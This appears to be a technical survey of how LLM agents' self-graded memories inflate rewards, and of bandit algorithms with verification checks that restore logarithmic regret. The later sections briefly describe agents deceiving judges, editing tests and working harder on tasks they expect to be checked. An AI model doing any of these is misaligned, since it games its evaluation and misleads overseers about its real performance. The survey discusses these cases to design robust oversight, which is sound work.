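The database agent answered 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark by writing SQL queries. BIRD runs each query and compares the result with that of a reference query, so accuracy here means true success. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their grades. One call to the model made a plan, another wrote the query, and a third graded it. The agent then stored the episode permanently.

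Asadolahi and colleagues call their correction LUCID. It changes an episode's grade from pass to fail if the stored query shows any of these signs:

- It crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name that does not appear in the question, which the agent may have copied from a misleading memory.

LUCID keeps the episode in the bank, so the agent can still see it as an example of a wrong answer. It never uses the reference query.

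About 90% of the episodes LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes. Lowering the grade of a right answer does harm, and if that harm is as large as the benefit of catching a wrong answer, the correction helps only when more than half of the flagged episodes are wrong. Assuming each of the three banks used for this check held a full run, LUCID caught only a little over a quarter of the wrong episodes, because a wrong query often runs normally and returns a plausible table.

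| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The two runs used different question orders. LUCID's average advantage over uncorrected memory was 2.9 percentage points, or about 44 more correct answers. The advantage was 1.9 points in the first run (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 points in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Each interval covers uncertainty within one run but not variation between question orders, so two runs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

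These results support the claim that inflated grades lowered the agent's accuracy, but the loss was too small to make memory harmful. Self-graded memory beat no memory by 1.6 points on average, although that advantage would be hard to distinguish from zero if the margin of error were like LUCID's.

LUCID also gives the agent information from running its queries. An agent without memory could use that information to notice a failed query and rewrite it before answering. Testing such an agent would show how much of the gain depends on correcting memory.

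The BIRD experiment does not measure true regret. The agent retrieved memories by similarity, not with a bandit algorithm, so its grades never affected which memories it used. Asadolahi and colleagues also did not measure how often the agent would have succeeded with each memory, which they would need to know to identify the best one.

### When accurate rewards still mislead

Memories can earn undeserved credit even if every reward is the true result. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "memory-reward trap", in which a memory that does not help appears to raise the success rate. This can happen when the agent always retrieves that memory alongside a useful one, because both then receive the same rewards.

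More data does not fix this. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error in estimating the success rate a memory would produce is

(attribution bias)² + (variance of rewards) / (number of uses).

Attribution bias is the part of a memory's record that comes from the other memories retrieved with it or from the kind of task the agent retrieves it for. Using the memory more times shrinks only the second term.

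A UCB bonus can worsen score inflation by leading the agent to retrieve weak memories more often alongside useful ones, so that the weak memories share credit for successes. Yang and colleagues tested this with MemRL on operating-system tasks, making 10% of the initial memories irrelevant or misleading. Over ten rounds, each bad memory received an average of 3.7 positive updates under MemRL alone and 7.2 with a UCB bonus. The success rate in the last round was 79.2% without the bonus and 78.4% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But the extra undeserved credit is a concern for any bandit algorithm that gives several memories the same reward.

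RoMeRL, the proposed alternative, keeps at most four memories for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most useful failure and the latest failure. A new memory that replaces one of these inherits its utility estimate. In the same test, bad memories received 2.4 positive updates on average and the success rate was 82.0%. Across three benchmarks, RoMeRL averaged 75.3%, compared with 72.4% for MemRL.

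Limiting the number of memories gives each one more feedback. Memories in RoMeRL had received about 30 updates since the agent stored them, compared with about 5 in MemRL. But if we treat each of the four places as an arm, its reward distribution changes whenever its contents do, so the logarithmic bounds' assumption of fixed reward distributions still fails. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that RoMeRL does not fully determine which memory caused a success. Kang and colleagues' comparison with and without a memory would address that problem more directly, but it requires extra runs or deliberate exploration.

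### Errors that survive deletion

Deleting a bad memory may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can recreate a faulty rule. The rule leads the agent to take a wrong action, the agent stores a record of that attempt, and a language model later derives the same rule from the record. A bandit algorithm that had correctly learned to avoid the original rule would have to learn to avoid the copy from scratch, because it has no data on the copy.

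Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept the rules they derived with agents that used each rule for one task and then discarded it. Both kept the records of past attempts. Success on new tasks was higher in all four comparisons when the agent discarded its rules:

| Model and benchmark | Rules kept | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
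| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but it doesn't show that the harm came from recreated errors. To investigate that, Wang and colleagues counted a rule as suspect if tasks that used it had a lower success rate. They then looked at whether rules derived from attempts that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. This was true in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could make both the old rule and the new one look bad, and Wang and colleagues present the result only as an association.

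They also gave an agent either useful or deliberately wrong rules on 30 tasks. It succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with useful ones (five more tasks) and 20% with wrong ones (about one fewer). An agent may be able to ignore some bad advice, although 30 tasks are too few to be confident.

Stored rules could still hurt an agent's performance after a judge approved them. On shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the success rate of an agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But the agent that normally discarded its rules dropped from 56.0% to 44.0% when it was given the approved rules.

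Wang and colleagues' agent also chooses whether to use its past attempts directly or draw strategies, action patterns or warnings from them. It chooses with a UCB-style bonus, but they state that the rule has no regret guarantee because the observations are weighted and change over time.

### Memory banks that settle on one answer

An average such as 42% wrong can combine very different outcomes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly answers the same question about an invented company. Its memory bank starts with ten records, either one or nine of which contain a false figure. At each of 150 steps, the agent reads eight records chosen at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the bank, never deleting anything.

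In the first 15 runs that started with nine false records, eight ended with at most 31% of records false and seven with more than 51%, including six above 93%. In a larger set of 220 runs, few ended in between. The same starting point can lead to a mostly clean memory bank or an almost entirely false one, depending on the model and on chance early in the run.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a "copy function", the probability that a model gives the false answer given the fraction of the records it reads that are false. They measured this function for five models and used it to simulate the process. For every model, the simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within one run in three of the observed share. Because the probability of copying rises with the number of false records, an early lead for either answer tends to grow. Affinity bandits have similar feedback.

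Requiring new records to agree with the majority already in the bank made the results worse. This check rejected correct answers, so every model's bank ended up about 99% false. An agent that tests new memories for consistency with old ones could also reject correct answers, even without an LLM judge.

Adding verified records helped most when they came early. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 47% to 20% when the true records came first, but only to 40% when the same number came last.

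This setup is much simpler than a working agent's memory. It involves no judge and no bandit algorithm, and the store accepts every answer unless a check is added. Because the company is invented, the model also has no knowledge of its own to rely on. With real facts, models copied a unanimous false answer 71% of the time when they knew little about the subject and 41% when they knew more. The results also depend on retrieving records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points in one of the two starting conditions.

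### When self-judged memory helps

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of self-judged memory. Its agent stores lessons from attempts that an LLM judge has labelled as successes or failures without a reference answer.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 web-browsing tasks from WebArena, which has its own checks for success, so the gains below are gains in true utility.

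| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The agents also needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the average fell from 9.7 to 8.3.

These gains suggest that a lenient judge does not necessarily ruin a memory bank. In a separate test of ReasoningBank on shopping tasks, more than half of the lessons labelled as successes came from failed attempts. Such lessons can still help, probably because a failed attempt may contain useful facts about a website, such as where to find a menu. ReasoningBank also retrieves lessons by similarity, so a wrong label does not make a lesson more likely to be used. A bandit algorithm would remove that protection by favouring memories with high scores.

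Later tests suggest that the gains depend on the agent and the order of the tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on all 812 WebArena tasks. The paper found the LLM judge too noisy, so it used the true results instead, and it ran each experiment three times.

With the tasks in the benchmark's usual order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). That order mostly runs from easy tasks to hard ones, so the agent collects sound lessons before it needs them. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with no memory.

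Some of the harmful lessons would have been sensible in a different environment. The agent kept writing lessons that recommended programming interfaces it could not access through a browser. On map tasks, it sometimes estimated distances with a formula instead of waiting for the website's route planner. This method occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent stored it and used it more often in later tasks. Giving the agent clearer instructions, the scoring rubric and records of failed actions recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

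Memory also increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Differences this large are a reason for caution about the two BIRD runs and the single runs common in earlier work.

Ouyang and colleagues show that self-judged memory can help a weaker agent on a favourable sequence of tasks, while Ye and colleagues show that a stronger agent may not benefit even when its rewards are accurate. The two experiments used different models and sources of feedback, so comparing them can't isolate the judge's effect on performance.

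### The missing measurement of true regret

A few experiments combine a bandit algorithm with an LLM judge, but each measures something else. The judge used by Cho and colleagues sees a reference answer, so it has much better information than a typical memory judge. Their regret figures, like those for ParetoBandit, are calculated from the system's own scores. U-Mem does not include a comparison with an agent that always uses the best memory.

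Overall accuracy is not enough to determine whether regret is logarithmic. An agent that loses 44 successes could lose nearly all of them early in a run or lose them at a steady rate throughout. Only the first pattern would be consistent with logarithmic regret, and telling the two apart requires a record of losses over time, preferably from runs of several lengths.

A direct test looks feasible with a benchmark such as BIRD. UCB1 or Thompson sampling would choose one memory for each question and learn only from the judge's score, while the researcher recorded the true result separately. Running the same algorithm with true results as its reward would show how much the judge's errors reduce its success rate. Calculating true regret also requires each memory's true success rate, and estimating one to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 trials. Ten fixed memories would need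 about 4,000 trials, which is practical, but 100 would need about 40,000. If the agent kept rewriting its memories, the researcher would have to measure the new versions as well.

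## Which additions restore logarithmic regret

Checking the true outcome of some tasks restores a logarithmic bound on true regret, however badly the judge errs, as long as each memory's true utility stays fixed. The number of checks also grows only with ln T. For memories A and B, this means about 1,800 checks over 10,000 tasks and 2,700 over a million, so checking is worthwhile on long runs or when checks take few resources.

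Corruption-robust bandit algorithms need no checks, but they tolerate only a limited total error in the scores. Multi-fidelity algorithms combine checks with judge scores, and can need fewer checks if the developer knows how wrong the judge can be about each memory.

### Algorithms that tolerate some corrupted scores

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study rewards that are mostly genuine but that an adversary sometimes alters, as in click fraud or fake restaurant reviews. Their theorems allow the adversary to alter the best arm's rewards, whereas Feng and colleagues' theorem for UCB assumes those rewards are unaltered. This matters because a judge that gives a failing grade to everything done with A can make UCB1 almost abandon A after about 60 uses.

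The simplest version requires a known cap C on the total alteration. The algorithm uses the surviving memories in turn and gives each one a confidence interval that extends above and below its average score by

√(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n,

where n is the number of uses so far and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The term C/n is the furthest that the alterations can have moved the average. The algorithm eliminates a memory once its whole interval lies below another memory's. Regret is then at most of order

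Σ [ln(KT/δ)/Δ(a) + C], summed over the worse arms.

Withholding up to 65 deserved passes from A is enough to keep UCB1 on B for almost all of a million tasks, which loses nearly 100,000 successes. In an idealised run with C = 65 and δ = 1%, the elimination algorithm drops B after about 11,500 uses of each memory and loses about 1,150 successes. In a run of 10,000 tasks, however, the algorithm would eliminate neither memory, even if every verdict were correct.

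Because a developer rarely knows C, Lykouris and colleagues also run several copies of the algorithm side by side. Copy 1 handles most tasks, while copy 5, for example, handles about one in 32 and so receives only about one in 32 of the altered scores. The rarely used copies learn slowly but are less affected by altered scores, so when one of them eliminates an arm, the faster copies must eliminate it too. The drawback is that the regret bound multiplies C by the number of arms, 1/Δ and logarithmic factors.

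Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improve this to an expected regret of order

K × C + Σ ln²(KT)/Δ(a).

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods of increasing length and never eliminates an arm. In each period it uses each arm a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², estimating the gap from the previous period only. An arm that received unfair scores in one period is therefore tried again in the next. The regret bound contains a squared logarithm, so it is slightly weaker than logarithmic regret, and they leave open whether the square can be avoided.

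BARBAR's published constants are too large for practical use. With δ = 1%, its first period would last about 20,000 tasks for A and B, and it would still use the two memories equally often after a million tasks.

A fault that affects only the start of a run is easier to handle. Gupta and colleagues show that an elimination algorithm can restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on tasks, discarding its earlier scores each time. The fault then adds regret of order C, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if nobody knows when it ended. If the developer can identify the affected scores, deleting them is simpler.

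### Why corruption-robust algorithms don't fix a biased judge

The term proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. Any algorithm can only guess during those rounds, so it loses about C/2. If a judge inflates a memory's score at every use, both C and the bound grow in proportion to T. For errors that occur in each round with a fixed probability η, the regret bound from Gupta and colleagues includes a term of about η × T.

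The definition of C weakens the guarantee for a memory agent. In both papers, C adds up the largest change in each round to any arm's reward, whether or not the algorithm used that arm. Suppose the judge would add 0.05 to B's score whenever the agent used B. UCB1 uses B rarely, so B's scores include only about 96 undeserved points over 10,000 tasks. But C is about 500, because it counts the 0.05 for every task, including those where the agent didn't use B.

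In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who alters the reward after seeing which arm the algorithm chose. They show that an expected total alteration of order ln T can force linear regret on any algorithm whose regret is logarithmic when rewards are unaltered. Jun and colleagues had already found this for UCB. The attacker reports a reward of zero for every arm except one bad arm. The altered rewards match those of an ordinary problem in which the bad arm is best, so the algorithm chooses the other arms only about ln T times.

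An LLM judge also scores work after the agent has chosen a memory, so its errors can follow the same pattern even if nobody intends them to. Corruption-robust algorithms therefore suit occasional faults, such as a batch of mislabelled records, but not a judge that consistently gives the wrong scores to work produced using a particular memory.

### Checking results until the best memory is clear

Rangi and colleagues also let the algorithm pay to see the true reward of the arm it has just used. Their attacker can alter any reward the algorithm doesn't pay to see, and by any amount.

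Their first algorithm, Secure-ETC, has two phases:

1. The agent tries the memories and checks every result, until the checked results identify the best memory with a probability of error of at most 1/T.
2. It uses that memory for the rest of the run and checks nothing.

The algorithm never uses the judge's scores, so its guarantee holds whatever the judge does. Its expected regret is of order Σ ln T/Δ(a), and its expected number of checks is of order Σ ln T/Δ(a)², with both sums over the suboptimal arms.

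Secure-ETC has a small chance of never leaving the first phase. The second algorithm, Secure-UCB, mixes the two phases. It picks the memory with the highest UCB-style index, calculated from checked results only, and then checks the new result if

n ≤ 1200 ln T / g².

Here n is the number of checked results for that memory, and g is a cautious estimate of the gap between the best two memories. The algorithm computes g by taking the lower confidence limit of the leading memory and subtracting the highest upper limit among the others. If the limits overlap, g is zero and the algorithm always checks. Once it has enough evidence, it stops checking the leader and ignores the leader's scores.

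Secure-UCB's regret and number of checks are of the same order as Secure-ETC's, but with much larger constants. Even if g were 1, the largest possible value, the rule would require about 11,000 checks of each memory at T = 10,000. With a gap of 0.1, the theorem applies only to runs of more than about 3.1 million tasks.

### How many checks are necessary

Rangi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed α below 1, an algorithm that makes fewer than (ln T)^α/KL checks is vulnerable to some attack that makes its regret grow faster than ln T once T is large enough. Here KL is the smallest divergence between the reward distributions of two arms. They summarise this as a requirement of order ln T checks, but the theorem leaves open slightly smaller amounts, such as ln T/ln ln T.

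In the proof, the attacker reports zero whenever the algorithm doesn't check, so only the checks provide information. After V checks, the probability of choosing a wrong arm is still at least exp(−KL × V). Keeping that probability near 1/T requires about (ln T)/KL checks.

The same calculation gave 451 uses of B with an honest reward. When the judge is worthless, a use of B provides evidence only if the agent checks it, so the agent needs about 451 checks of B. That figure assumes that the agent already knows A's success rate almost exactly. With an honest reward, it learns this rate from the thousands of uses of A it makes anyway, but here it needs additional checks of A.

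If the agent checks A and B equally often, the hardest alternative to rule out is that both succeed on 55% of tasks. The number of checks n for each memory then satisfies

n × [kl(0.5, 0.55) + kl(0.6, 0.55)] = ln T,

which gives about 910 checks of each memory for 10,000 tasks. The 910 uses of B lose about 91 successes. For a million tasks, the agent needs about 1,365 checks of each and loses about 137 successes.

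A large bank still requires many checks. Over a run of 10,000 tasks, an agent with 99 memories like B needs at least 99 × 451 checks, or about 45,000, which is more than four per task.

### Adding the price of a check

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies bandits that pay a fixed price for each reward they observe, and it includes that price in regret:

total loss = true regret + price × number of checks.

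The price of a check must be in the same units as regret. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgment as an illustration. If a successful task is worth $50, a $5 check is equivalent to 0.1 successes. Running a program's tests may cost almost nothing, while an expert's review of a contract could cost more than the task is worth.

The table uses the estimates above, with equal checking of A and B followed by a permanent choice.

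| Price of a check | Total loss, 10,000 tasks | Total loss, 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 successes | 109 | 164 |
| 0.1 successes | 273 | 410 |
| 1 success | 1,911 | 2,867 |
| No checks, both memories used equally | 500 | 50,000 |

When a check costs as much as a success is worth, checking to this standard over 10,000 tasks loses more than using B on every task. Over a million tasks, it saves more than 47,000 successes compared with using the memories equally often. For any fixed price per check and fixed gaps, the total loss is logarithmic because both of its parts are.

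Rangi and colleagues show that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case sum of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3). With V checks and K arms, an algorithm can't reliably detect a gap much smaller than √(K/V), and missing a gap of that size adds about T × √(K/V) regret. For a fixed K, the sum of this regret and V is smallest when V is of order T^(2/3). *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) treats this as the standard worst-case rate for bandit problems in which each reward observation carries a penalty.

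Some of these models also let the algorithm pay to see the reward of an arm it did not use. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends this to tasks that come with a description. A memory agent could do the same by running a task twice, giving the user the result produced with A, and checking the result produced with B without delivering it. Testing B would then lose no successes, but the agent would have to pay for the second run and the check. This works for answering a question but not for sending an email or issuing a refund, unless the agent has a realistic test environment.

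### Using judge scores to save checks

Secure-ETC and Secure-UCB throw away every judge score. A different approach is to keep the scores and use random checks to correct them. If the agent checks each result with probability q, it can record

- the judge score, if it doesn't check, and
- the judge score + (true result − judge score)/q, if it does.

The average of these values tends to the true utility, however biased the judge is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a more efficient method based on random audits. Its confidence intervals stayed valid when all the judges were biased upwards, when their errors had a correlation of 0.82, and when every judge failed on the same 8% of cases. A poor judge affects only how many human labels the method needs.

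The saving depends on how well the verdicts predict the truth. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.31 for A's work, the correlation between verdict and truth is about 0.61. Unlimited judge scores could reduce the number of checks of A by at most 37% for the same precision. For B, the memory the judge misjudges most, the leniency is 0.54, the correlation is 0.40 and the limit is 16%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews a study needs, based on the same kind of predictability. Lee and colleagues compare the variance of corrected judge scores with that of human labels alone, and the better choice depends on the judge's error rates and the success rate.

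The agent must also choose carefully which results it checks. The true success rate with B is 50%, but the agent would find 62.5% if it checked only the work that the judge passed, and 18% if it checked only the work that the judge failed. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) makes this point about choosing between AI service configurations, where audits tend to go to the results that look most uncertain. Its method corrects for this selection, directs audits to where they could change the decision, and stops once one configuration is clearly best. In a case study with chatbot comparisons, the paper uses human verdicts as the audits and allows the judge's bias to differ between chatbots.

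A method of this kind could replace the first phase of Secure-ETC. The logarithmic bound would still hold if the probability of a wrong choice were at most 1/T and the expected length of the phase grew no faster than ln T.

### Reserving checks for memories the judge can't rule out

In a multi-fidelity bandit problem, the algorithm can learn about each arm from a cheap, inaccurate source or an expensive, accurate one. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap source that may become more accurate with use, such as an LLM judge that receives further training. Its algorithm, TACC, requires a known error bound e(n) for each arm. After n judge scores, the average expected score must lie within e(n) of the arm's true utility.

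TACC calculates two upper limits on each memory's true utility:

- average judge score + G(n) + e(n), after n judge scores, and
- average checked result + G(m), after m checks.

The term G(n) = √(ρ ln(2KT/δ)/n) covers chance error, where ρ is a constant and T is the largest number of queries the budget allows. Both limits are valid, so the algorithm uses the smaller one. It then selects the memory with the highest limit and decides how to evaluate it:

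1. If G(n) is still at or above a threshold γ, it asks the judge.
2. If not, it may still ask the judge when a few more scores would lower e(n) by a worthwhile amount. The total cost of these extra scores can't exceed the price of one check.
3. Otherwise it pays for a true check.

The regret bound is of order

judge price × Σ Δ(a) ln T/γ² + check price × Σ ln T/Δ(a).

The first sum covers all the worse memories. The second covers only those the judge did not rule out, so a good judge can remove most of the largest contribution to regret.

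However, Lu and colleagues calculate regret as the cost of each query multiplied by the memory's gap. Checking the best memory therefore adds no regret, because its gap is zero. Once TACC has enough judge scores for that memory, it pays for a check every time it selects the memory. This makes sense when the goal is to spend a fixed evaluation budget, but a deployed agent's checking costs would grow in proportion to T. The agent would need to stop checking once it was clear which memory was best, as Secure-ETC does.

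The error bound also has to be small. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.31 for every memory. A memory that never succeeds would score 0.31, so its error bound would have to be at least 0.31 and its upper limit at least 0.62. That is above A's true success rate of 0.60, so the judge couldn't rule out even this memory. The developer would first have to correct the scores for the judge's known error rates. If the corrected scores were never off by more than 0.03, B's upper limit would settle at 0.56 or below, and the judge could rule B out.

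### The LLM-judge experiment

Lu and colleagues tested TACC on four simple methods for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One method uses word overlap, for example, and another uses only the second sentence. A true check compared the method's answer with the known label and used 500 times as much of the budget as a judge score, so the total budget of 128,000 allowed at most 256 checks.

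The main experiment simulated the judge's bias. The judge's average score was the method's true accuracy plus 0.05, plus a further error that shrank with use. The algorithms that combined judge scores with checks received a valid error bound.

| Algorithm | Mean regret over 200 runs |
|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 |
| UCB with true checks only | 5,083 |
| TACC without the extra judge scores | 5,201 |
| A fixed rule for switching to checks | 5,359 |
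| Judge scores only | 6,808 |

These methods made TACC's regret 21% lower than with checks alone. But Lu and colleagues also compare the algorithms run by run, and there they report an average advantage of 619, not the 1,060 implied by the table. The two figures should be equal if they come from the same runs, so the true advantage may be closer to 12%. The other two algorithms that combined the judge with checks did slightly worse than checks alone.

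The simulated bias was also mild, because its lasting part was 0.05 for every method, and a bias shared by all methods can't change their ranking. None of the methods could influence the judge.

When Lu and colleagues removed the lasting bias, TACC's regret fell to 143, compared with about 2,700 for checks alone. This suggests the approach works best with a judge that becomes accurate. But the two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the regret for checks alone also fell by almost half, even though that algorithm never uses the judge.

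A further test replaced the simulated judge with a small model trained on increasing amounts of labelled data. The model's accuracy rose from 49% with 32 examples to 70% with 2,048. TACC again beat checks alone, but its advantage over the other two combined algorithms was small enough to be due to chance, and using the improving judge alone did better than TACC. The training labels complicate this result, because if each used as much of the budget as a true check, 2,048 labels would use about a million, four times the test's budget of 256,000.

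### Keeping the error bound valid

Lu and colleagues leave estimating the error bound from data to future work. For a memory agent, the harder problem is that the bound may stop holding once the agent selects memories by score. In Zhou's programming experiment, the judge inflated the scores of its top-rated programs almost three times as much as those of random programs, so a bound based on random programs would have been far too small.

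An agent that writes new memories can also find weaknesses in the judge that did not affect its old memories. Keeping the bound would then require fresh checks of work done with each new memory. If the agent adds memories at a steady rate, the number of these checks grows in proportion to T.

A developer could instead continue random checks throughout the run. Checking 1% of results takes 100 checks per 10,000 tasks, so the number of checks also grows linearly, though slowly. Random checks are also slow to reveal a problem. If the success rate of the memory in use fell from 60% to 50%, it would take about 150 checks for the evidence to favor a fall by 20 to 1. At a 1% rate, those checks would span about 15,000 tasks, over which the agent would lose about 1,500 successes.

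Secure-ETC has no error bound to maintain, but its final choice is permanent. If A stops working, for example because a website changes, the agent will not notice.

### When the check has errors of its own

All of these guarantees assume that the check is correct. If it makes errors, it is another fallible judge that takes more resources to run, and true regret stays logarithmic only if the check ranks the best memory first.

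A larger model is a risky substitute for a true check. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, outputs from a model that had learned to deceive a small judge also deceived the larger model used as the standard. A program's tests can also be unreliable if the agent can edit them or if a memory records the expected answers. The best checks examine something the agent can't rewrite directly, such as the final state of a database that it can change only by doing the task.

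The agent should also not be able to tell which tasks will be checked. If it worked more carefully on those tasks, the checks would overstate its success on the rest. Choosing the tasks to check at random, after the work is finished, avoids this.

### When no true check exists

For some work, human judgment is the best available definition of success. If a short story is meant to please its readers, their ratings are the true reward, and the methods above apply with readers as the expensive source. For other work, the true result comes late, as when a customer reopens a support request. The agent can use these delayed results as checks if it records which memory it used.

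No algorithm can guarantee logarithmic true regret from the judge's scores alone, because the same scores can arise whether B is better or merely overrated. Using the memories equally often removes bias caused by unequal use, but not bias caused by a memory's own text. Additional evidence with largely independent errors can make the scores more accurate, but it gives a guarantee only if someone can bound the remaining errors.

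If a developer can justify such a limit, the agent can still delete some memories safely. Suppose the inflation of any two memories differs by at most 0.15. If one memory's expected score is more than 0.15 below another's, it can't be the best, and the agent can delete it. The scores of 0.664 for A and 0.720 for B differ by only 0.056, so the agent has to keep both.
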